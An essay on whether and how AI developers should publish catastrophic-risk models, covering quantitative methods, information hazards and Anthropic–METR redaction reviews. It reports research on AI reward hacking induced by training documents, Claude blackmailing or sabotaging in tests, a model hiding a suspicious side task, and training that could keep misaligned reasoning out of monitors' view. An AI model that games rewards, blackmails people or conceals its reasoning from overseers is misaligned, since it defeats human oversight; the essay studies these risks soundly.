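# Confidentiality and Information Hazards as Limits on Publishing AI Risk Models

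## What an AI risk model contains and why publish it

An AI risk model describes the steps by which an AI system could contribute to a harm, with a likelihood for each step and a size for the harm. Engineers have long built risk models for nuclear plants and aircraft. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now face demands to do the same for catastrophes: a terrorist group that uses an AI system to plan a biological attack, say, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. (AI researchers also call the systems themselves "models", which is a different sense of the word.)

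A risk model produces a risk estimate, which may be a figure, such as "0.01 events a year", or a verbal verdict, such as "very low". A developer or regulator can compare the estimate with a threshold, which is a level set in advance at which somebody must act, for instance by holding back a release. Outsiders can check the estimate only if they know how the developer reached it. But some details of the derivation may be information hazards, which are true information that could cause harm if it spread. Developers therefore publish only part of the derivation, and people disagree about which parts to withhold.

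### How analysts build one

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, such as a dangerous ability of an AI system, to a harm in the world. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to that scenario. A test score alone provides neither a scenario nor a risk estimate. A high score on a hacking test measures what the AI system can do, but the damage also depends on who gets hold of the system, whom they attack and how well the victim defends itself.

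Touzet and most of the co-authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation that has also published one of the more detailed methods for quantifying such steps. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by choosing a threat pathway, a sequence of steps that could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, combining the types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possible combinations, which the team narrows down by precedent and plausibility. Amateurs, for example, rarely attack well-guarded defence targets.

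Next they split the pathway into quantities that an expert could estimate: how many actors attempt the attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. How finely to split the pathway is a judgment call. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI system, but an expert who answers one broad question ("would this group get in?") implicitly includes routes that a list of narrow steps leaves out.

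The first set of figures is the baseline, the risk from the same attackers with little or no AI help. It is based largely on past incidents and historical frequencies, and a specialist reviews the result. SaferAI tested one of its reviewers by planting three false estimates, each with a false rationale, among twelve. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it shows that an informed reader can catch false estimates when the inputs and the reasons for them are open to inspection.

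The risk model accounts for AI help by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The experts estimate how likely an attacker is to get through a given step with the help of an AI system if a particular task is the hardest that the system can reliably solve. They do this for about five levels of difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their degree of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and revise them, and the team pools the revised answers. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills.

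The last step is to combine the inputs using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from the range an expert gave, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of totals supports claims of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

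### An invented example

Suppose that twenty groups could attempt some harm and that 10% of them try in a given year. That makes 2 attempts a year. Each attempt has to get through three steps, which succeed with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. All of these figures are invented, and the steps can stay nameless because the arithmetic does not depend on what they are:

2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 successes a year

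That is one success a century, on average. Now suppose that an AI system makes the second step easier and doubles its probability to 0.4:

2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 successes a year

The expected wait falls to fifty years. A full risk model would also multiply the expected number of successes per year by the harm from each. If each success caused $1 billion in harm (also an invented figure), the expected loss would rise from $10 million to $20 million a year.

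The multiplication works only if each probability is the chance of passing that step for attackers who have already passed the earlier ones. The result also hides how uncertain the inputs may be. If the experts agree on everything except the third step, which they put anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1, the baseline runs from 0.002 to 0.02 successes a year. The top of that range equals the central estimate with AI help. This disagreement may undermine the claim that the risk is small, but it doesn't affect the claim that AI doubles the risk, because the third probability cancels out of the ratio.

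The second sum also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 2. If more groups try because the second step is easier, and the share of groups that try rises from 10% to 20%, the answer is 0.04. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this link between the chance of success and the number of actors. For simplicity, they also set the allowance for unmodelled routes to zero, and they expect to underestimate risks in which rare, enormous losses dominate.

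Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger version of the point about missing routes in *Dark Speculation*. They think many AI catastrophes are ones that nobody has imagined, so nobody can assign them a probability. They propose a repeated process in which one team writes detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters prices them. This would lengthen the list of threat pathways but could never show that the list is complete, so any total would cover only the pathways that somebody thought to include.

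### Four things a developer could publish

A developer holding the invented risk model could release any of the following:

- **The total:** 0.01 successes a year without AI help and 0.02 with it.
- **The inputs:** twenty groups, 10%, the three probabilities, and the new value for the second.
- **The evidence for the inputs:** the incident records, test results and expert answers that favour 0.4 over, say, 0.3.
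- **The reasoning that links them:** that an attacker needs all three steps, that AI helps with the second alone, and that the number of attempts does not change.

These parts can easily be separated. A reader who has only the total cannot tell whether AI doubled the second probability or doubled the number of groups able to try, and the two call for different remedies. A reader who also has the inputs can redo the calculation but must still take the 0.4 on trust. The evidence would help the reader judge that number, but it would not reveal the assumption about attempts, which is part of the reasoning and could double the answer in this example.

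A developer can also publish the reasoning at length and no figures at all. That is closer to what happens now.

### What publication is for

One purpose of publishing a risk model is to find errors in it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the dangers of the company's own systems and argued that catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in the analysis. METR had also seen some non-public material, so its findings cannot be credited to publication alone. Still, outsiders can judge METR's objection better when they can read the argument it addresses.

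Publication could also let readers compare developers. This is hard at present because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' safety frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, and in how often they test. Estimates in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, would at least let readers see how much developers disagree about risk.

The third use is to hold developers to thresholds. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues take as a precedent, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a similar limit for AI, on probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year. If the limit in the invented example were 0.015 successes a year, the baseline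 would pass and the AI-assisted figure would fail. A rating of "low" can be tested this way only if "low" was defined beforehand.

### Numbers and words in current practice

The best available count of developers that publish risk figures comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' documents on how they will manage catastrophic risks. On a strict reading, none of the companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none stated the most risk it would accept as a severity multiplied by a probability. Eight of the twelve at least partly described in words the harm they would not tolerate.

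xAI listed five concrete steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, the only risk model that Stelling and colleagues found in any framework, but gave no likelihoods. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms on a verbal scale from low to very high. NVIDIA's formula multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but had no apparent connection to particular threat pathways. At least three companies put numbers on the harm. xAI wrote of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, OpenAI of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Magic, a smaller developer, also defined severe harm partly in numbers. None of them said what probability of such harm it would accept.

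Other published figures look like risk estimates but are test scores. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI committed to keeping its systems' answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biological and chemical queries, and their dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for relying on benchmarks in this way. Such a score could be evidence for one input to a risk model, but it doesn't measure anyone's chance of being harmed.

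The count of twelve covers only frameworks, not reports on individual AI systems, where a probability might appear. It also uses Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Later evidence is still consistent with the count. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies and criticized even the fuller frameworks because they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It urged Anthropic, its top scorer, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework. Z.ai has since worked on one with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, published in November as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

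Anthropic offers the clearest example of a risk estimate given in words. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk of the system's actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk, the risk from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

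The August report has much of the structure of a mathematical risk model. It names eight threat pathways and breaks the risk into terms, each a product of further terms. But it gives many of these terms ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low", which cannot be multiplied. A careful reader can follow the reasoning but cannot tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

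Developers have the best access to evidence about their own systems, but they describe risk in words, and most numerical estimates come from outsiders with much less access. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked experts about self-spreading malicious programs. Their median probability of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. The sample was small and GovAI stresses the uncertainty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks each a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths, between 2025 and 2030.

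This can happen even when developers have nothing to hide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on explicit risk estimates for frontier AI and little guidance on how to present them. It also warns that a simplified score can close off discussion too early. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but accept that it is not always feasible. But Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage can turn out wrong, which obliges the forecaster to revisit the risk model, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise almost never can. That seems right, and their method partly answers the worry about false precision because it produces a range, which a developer who distrusts a single figure could publish instead.

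## What a published risk model can give away

A developer willing to publish a range of risk figures may still want to withhold the threat pathway behind them, because some readers could use it to do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways in which true information can be dangerous. Only some of his categories apply to risk models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to public facts and so shows an adversary which of them matter.

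Information may be worth publishing even if it is hazardous. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm.

### A route for attackers

A group that wants to cause a catastrophe has to search through many possible methods, most of which would fail. Risk modellers do much the same search for defensive reasons. Murray and colleagues, for example, narrowed down the cyberattacks worth modelling to a shortlist. An attacker could read such a list as advice, even if every fact on it was already public.

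Probabilities make the advice more specific. In the three-step example, AI raises the chance of success at the second step from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of success at the third step is only 0.05. An attacker who knew this would use an AI system for the second step and spend money on expertise for the third.

How much an attacker gains from a published risk model depends on its level of detail. Repeating the widely published claim that AI might help a novice plan a biological attack adds almost nothing. An ordered list of the tasks involved, with the chance of failing at each, would help an attacker more. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer that withholds "full details of the constituent steps and tasks within a threat scenario" while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

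*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop of specialists, who suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which can be more sensitive and may not carry over to other settings. In the invented example, a critic needs the structure to find the assumption about attempts, whereas the probabilities would help an attacker allocate effort. But the participants also wanted to reserve some structural components for trusted technical bodies. They were right, because a sequence of steps that nobody has thought of before is itself an idea hazard, even with the numbers removed.

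Bostrom points out that hiding information can also be risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable. The British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, in the 1980s and turned it into a bestseller. A blacked-out line beside the words "most likely pathway" in a risk model could similarly draw attention to what was removed.

### Which safeguards matter most

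A developer's risk estimate may be low only because of its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitors that look for misuse. To justify the estimate, the developer has to explain how much each safeguard contributes. If it credits one filter with bringing the second step in the example from 0.4 back to 0.2, readers learn that defeating the filter would double the risk again. If it gives its monitoring no credit, readers also learn that they can probably ignore the monitoring. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard, meaning that an adversary becomes stronger by obtaining the information.

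Knowledge of a defence can also improve the attack directly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this transferability in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and illustrate it with Grover, an AI system that writes fake news articles. A University of Washington team built Grover and a detector for its output to study the threat. When the team kept only the articles that passed the detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering in private.

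A risk model rarely needs to include anything as usable as a working detector. A developer can rate a safeguard's contribution without describing how to get around it. But an attacker can learn where to start from the rating alone, and the more honestly a developer admits that everything depends on one safeguard, the more useful the admission is to both critics and attackers.

### Trade secrets and faster rivals

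Some of the evidence for a risk estimate concerns how the developer trained the system. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests in which Anthropic's AI system Claude could blackmail an engineer or sabotage a rival's work to reach a goal. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1%. This took 3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with about 85 million for training on scenarios resembling the tests. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's written principles, without which the rate was 19%.

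These figures support a claim about safety, but a competitor could also use them to decide which step of the recipe to copy. Anthropic chose to publish them. Withholding them would have guarded against what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, the risk that another firm obtains a company's methods and weakens its position. The public had little to fear from disclosure, because rivals that copied the recipe might build systems that behave better.

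Evidence about capabilities is harder to judge. A developer might support an estimate of its own rate of progress by naming the research tasks it gives to AI systems or the training changes that produced the largest gains. A rival could use either to build stronger systems sooner. This is a competitiveness hazard for the developer, because the rival gains at its expense. It may also be a development hazard, Bostrom's term for progress that creates dangerous capabilities no matter who is ahead. Anthropic cited the risk of accelerating other developers when it redacted evidence in 2026.

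Bostrom admits that the line between the two categories is vague, and his military example shows why. A country far ahead of its enemies invents a new generation of weapons. If it can keep only about one generation secret, its lead soon shrinks back to what it was, and both sides now have more destructive weapons. The same leak has taken away the country's new advantage and made the world more dangerous. A similar leak between AI developers could leave everyone with less time to prepare safeguards.

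However, the safety argument depends on more premises than the commercial one. It assumes that rivals would not soon have found the method themselves, and that their faster progress would raise the total risk. It also has the uncomfortable implication that a developer who thinks faster progress is dangerous has a reason to slow its own research as well as keep it secret.

A reader who sees only a redaction cannot tell whether safety or commercial advantage was the decisive reason for it. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. The safety reason may be true even when the developer also has a commercial motive, but the developer's word is weak evidence for it, because a company that cared only about its competitive position would have every incentive to say the same.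 Its conduct elsewhere is better evidence. If it reveals similar details when recruiting staff or advertising a product, the safety reason is hard to believe.

### Text that trains later AI systems

A published description of how an AI system might misbehave can end up among the texts from which later systems learn how AI systems behave. This kind of leak is peculiar to AI, because systems such as Claude first go through a stage called pretraining, in which they learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet.

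In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which an AI system earns a high score by violating the intent of a task, for instance by tampering with the code that grades its work. The team had Claude write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it cheats in this way whenever it can and one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. The team continued the pretraining of several AI systems on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat.

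In the largest system, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate system, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. One of the other sizes showed no increase, which the team could not explain. Reasoning aimed at maximising reward increased more sharply, from 0.5% to 7.3% of responses in the largest system. The most blatant cheating stayed rare. After light training that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku tried to overwrite the tests on programming problems in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version that had seen neither set of documents.

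More realistic post-training removed most of this. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or close to it. Small increases in milder cheating remained, though some may have been noise. The experiment was also designed to produce an effect. The systems were trained on about 150 million tokens of documents about cheating, all together at the end of pretraining. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, or roughly 44 million words. A risk report of 50,000 words would be about a thousandth of that.

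Even so, the result supports an argument for keeping new threat pathways private. Anything on the public internet may become training data, so on this view a person who thinks of a new way for an AI system to cause harm should tell only the few people able to prevent it. The drawback is that researchers outside the large laboratories would no longer know which threats insiders take most seriously, and so could not correct the insiders' judgments. A more moderate version would withhold only threats that are new, hard to think of, or exceptionally severe.

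Later experiments give this argument mixed support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They then tested the models on scenarios in which an AI assistant could take an acceptable or a harmful action. Many of the scenarios came from published writing on AI risk. One drew on a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI system that designs a successor loyal to itself.

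A system trained on ordinary internet text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved ones reduced it to 9%. But the increase to 51% appeared only in scenarios that matched the added documents. On a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks, the rate was 40% with or without the documents about bad behavior. After post-training, the system trained on those documents chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

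The fall to 31% is the better evidence for secrecy, but the filter removed science fiction and general discussion of AI along with the research. If one developer kept quiet about one threat pathway, the effect would not be comparable. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a member of the team said they did not expect to recommend such filtering, partly because AI systems that knew little about AI risk would be worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers.

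OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same synthetic documents on a larger system, similar to the company's o4-mini, and followed them with reasoning training. The documents still affected answers to questions much like those they contained. In more realistic conversations, the system trained on documents about good behaviour did not differ consistently from the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and their average scores were about the same on tasks where they acted on their own. OpenAI left out safety training, so safety training cannot explain why the effect faded.

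However, Kutasov and colleagues think that expectations from pretraining matter where safety training has gaps. They trace Claude's blackmail in tests largely to situations its safety training had not covered, where it fell back on ideas about AI that it had probably picked up from science fiction. This is the most worrying finding for publishers of new threat pathways, because nobody has yet trained a system to avoid a new threat. Training the system on better examples may be an alternative to secrecy. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

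In one well-documented case, published safety research leaked into a commercial system. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had instructions to protect the interests of "Jones Foods", a fictional poultry company from an earlier experiment. About 150,000 transcripts of that experiment had entered the pretraining data without the prompts that explained the fiction. Further training largely removed the behaviour, and Anthropic considers a broader effect on the system very unlikely. But the company could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment, because the system had already been trained on the material.

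Anthropic now puts canary strings in its published transcripts. These markers let developers find the files and exclude them from training, but only if developers look for them. For risk models, the case suggests more caution about raw evidence, such as transcripts and test questions, than about written explanations of the reasoning. Descriptions of how developers monitor an AI system's written reasoning may also need more care. Tice and colleagues single them out as text that might still be worth filtering, because a later system could use them to infer when somebody is watching.

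### Estimating the marginal hazard

A leak matters only to the extent that it changes what somebody can do. One way to estimate this is to multiply three quantities:

marginal hazard = chance that a capable adversary uses the information × what it adds to public knowledge × harm

The marginal hazard of publishing a threat pathway can be estimated by multiplying the chance that an adversary uses it, the increase in the adversary's chance of success over what public information already allows, and the harm that success would cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group uses a published pathway, and that success would cause $1 billion in harm. If the pathway is familiar and raises the group's chance of success from 1% to 1.2%, the marginal hazard is 0.1 × 0.002 × $1 billion, or $200,000. If it is new and raises the chance from 1% to 5%, the marginal hazard is $4 million. In this invented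 example, publishing the new pathway is 20 times as hazardous as publishing the familiar one, even though both lead to the same catastrophe.

The formula counts only harm to the public. A trade secret that would help nobody hurt anyone scores zero, however much money the developer would lose if it leaked, so the test gives a rough way to separate commercial reasons for withholding information from safety reasons. For information that speeds up rivals, the "adversary" is a competitor who may mean no harm, and the last term is the extra risk from stronger systems arriving sooner. This risk is very hard to estimate, but a developer that withholds evidence because of it is implicitly claiming that it is large.

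How much a published risk model helps an adversary depends partly on the adversary's skill. A state with excellent scientists may gain nothing because it can work out the pathway unaided, and an incompetent group may gain nothing because it cannot carry out the steps. Shevlane and Dafoe place the greatest danger in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, among people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A general insight helps capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves, while a ready-made tool helps people with much less skill. The fact that one expert adversary already knows everything in a risk model is therefore a poor argument for publishing it.

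Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every developer reasoned this way, everything would be published. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. Attention hazards call for a similar correction, because assessors may score public facts as adding nothing even when the risk model has picked out the three that matter from ten thousand.

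The formula covers only the harm from publishing, so the result still has to be weighed against the errors outsiders might catch and the warnings defenders might use. Its inputs are at least as uncertain as the risk model's, and the developer usually supplies them, so I would not trust the result to two significant figures. The formula is more useful for getting a developer to say which of the three terms it thinks is large.

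### The case against secrecy

Computer security specialists have argued about publication for far longer, and many of them distrust secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which the users can change, should need to stay secret. Specialists criticize systems that depend on hiding their design as "security through obscurity." Similarly, a researcher who finds a software flaw commonly tells the maker first, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Publishing puts pressure on slow companies and lets other programmers learn from the mistake.

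These ideas shaped an early dispute over publishing AI research. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics also drew on computer security. The team behind Grover, another text generator, argued that attackers could easily build their own system, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that relying on obscurity did not work. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding the original was futile.

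Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness works for software because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes the problem completely, and it reaches users through an automatic update. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Where defenders cannot act on what they read, publication may mainly help attackers. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would be worse still, because it would not help anyone build a better bunker against a nuclear attack.

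Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to resemble these cases, because AI often exploits social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. However, they deliberately leave out benefits other than security, though they mention that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account, which is one of the main reasons to publish a risk model.

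Their test gives different results for different parts of a risk model. The reasoning behind an estimate is the part most like software. If it is published, outsiders can point out bad assumptions that might otherwise go unnoticed, and the developer can correct them within days. Attackers gain little from the exchange.

Whether to publish details of safeguards is harder to decide. If an AI system runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix a weakness for every user at once, so it makes sense to publish the weakness after fixing it. The developer can't do this once people have downloaded the system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer would describe the general design and hide only the details it can change, as one changes a key. But people trust ciphers with public designs because those ciphers have survived years of public attempts to break them, and filters on AI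 systems have no comparable record. Secrecy may protect the filters for a while, but a developer that relies on it should include the chance of discovery in its risk estimate.

For a pathway to a biological attack, the defenders may be hospitals, public health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. They need time and money to respond, and the developer can contact many of them privately. Publishing the steps therefore helps potential attackers more than defenders, unless the defenders have ignored a private warning and need public pressure. Governments and voters cannot respond to an acceleration in AI research that they have not heard about, so publishing the rate of progress helps them, while publishing the training methods behind it mostly helps rivals. But a sceptical reader may need to know something about the methods before believing the rate.

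The comparison with software also assumes that whoever finds a problem is willing to report it. Participants in the 2026 workshop asked what would protect a developer from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a dangerous scenario before a fix was in place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that without such protection, developers may have strong reasons to suppress the information. The simplest way to avoid even having to redact a scenario is to leave it out of the risk model.

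## How redaction works and where it fails

A developer can keep a dangerous scenario in its full risk report and redact it from the public version. A few trusted readers get the whole text, while everyone else sees a mark where a passage or figure was removed and depends on those readers to say whether anything important is missing.

A series of reports and reviews by Anthropic and METR, which began in 2025, provides an unusually full public record of how redaction works. Most of it concerns sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

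### From draft to public version

The series began with a pilot report, in which Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by its AI system Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. In August 2025 the company gave a small team at METR the full draft, its proposed cuts, and the replacement wording. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which reviews such reports internally, also saw the uncut text, and technical employees more broadly had access to it. Anthropic asked METR and the internal team whether the cuts were appropriate, but kept the final decision for itself.

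Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting a passage. It could remove text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or text that would expose commercially sensitive details with too little public benefit to justify publishing them. It used nearly the same grounds in a report of April 2026. Anthropic chose these grounds itself, whereas some laws that require publication set their own. The commercial ground needs more outside scrutiny because the company must weigh its own losses against a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

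METR assessed the redactions on scope, justification, balance and materiality in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Scope means the general nature and extent of the cuts. METR called Anthropic's cuts relatively small. Anthropic had removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains its AI systems, how those systems differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. It had also marked every cut where it occurred. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the cuts did not affect the rest of the text.

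Under justification, the reviewer says whether it agrees with the developer's reasons for the redactions. METR agreed that everything Anthropic had removed fell under misuse or commercial sensitivity, and thought the details would plausibly have helped competitors. Under balance, the reviewer weighs the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR found the balance reasonable because it thought that publishing each removed detail would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made matters worse.

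Whether a redaction is material matters most to a reader deciding whether to believe the report's conclusion. METR defined a material redaction as one that bears on its substantive disagreements with the report. Taken literally, that definition would miss a redaction that explains why the reviewer agrees. METR was right to apply the test more broadly. The redactions it found material helped explain its agreement with the report.

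One of these was an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier system. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware. The other was a set of details about how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to carry out serious sabotage, and it based this argument partly on Opus 4 continuing a gradual trend from earlier systems. A sudden jump in effective compute would have weakened that argument.

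METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence for the public. The company did not publish the estimate, but it added a statement that it had shared one with METR, along with some details about Opus 4.1. METR thought it appropriate to withhold the contents and said that no other redaction was material to its assessment.

A redaction can be justified and still withhold information that matters to a report's conclusion. METR's agreement that the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1 rested on redacted information, so the public has to take METR's word for it. METR had to rely on Anthropic for the compute estimate. Anthropic explained part of its method at first and more later, but METR could not directly verify the result.

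The right to ask questions proved at least as useful as access to the unredacted text. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised Claude for misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. Such penalties could teach an AI system to keep those thoughts out of the text that monitors read. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted draft with the full one would probably not have revealed this. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

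### Five footnotes

METR used the same criteria in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on a later system, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". Labelling each redaction is more useful than a general notice at the front, because readers can see whether each gap is there for commercial or public safety reasons.

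The redaction labels were only roughly right. METR accepted the four commercial ones, but noted that one of those passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have changed the remaining label to "public safety and operational security reasons". Only someone who had read the redacted text could have made these small corrections.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. This mild criticism shows a limitation of all-or-nothing cuts, which can remove harmless sentences along with a sensitive one.

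The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions, and some of what Anthropic told METR privately mattered more. METR had asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and the answers included facts missing from the report. For example, Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, and had published a worryingly high score. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

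METR handled these private answers well. When one settled an objection, METR kept the objection in its review and labeled it as resolved by private correspondence. For example, METR wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR withdrew the objection without repeating the explanation. Readers can't judge whether the explanation was good, but they at least know that Anthropic gave one.

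The reviewer's own text can also reveal confidential information. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, and METR reworded one minor objection because it revealed too much about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR disclosed the change and stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that some redactions are hard even to describe clearly without revealing what they hide.

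### Evidence that was never in the document

METR's four criteria apply to material that a developer has removed. They do not cover omission, where a document relies on evidence it never contained and nothing marks the gap. In March, METR said it had not assessed whether Anthropic should have included the contents of their private correspondence, but in METR's next review, omission was the main problem.

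METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* about AI systems that automate research. Its paragraph on redactions is very short because Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any. In the same paragraph, METR warns that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence: internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

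(The February report as a whole did contain redactions. Anthropic marked an entire appendix as redacted in the table of contents, without a title to indicate its subject.)

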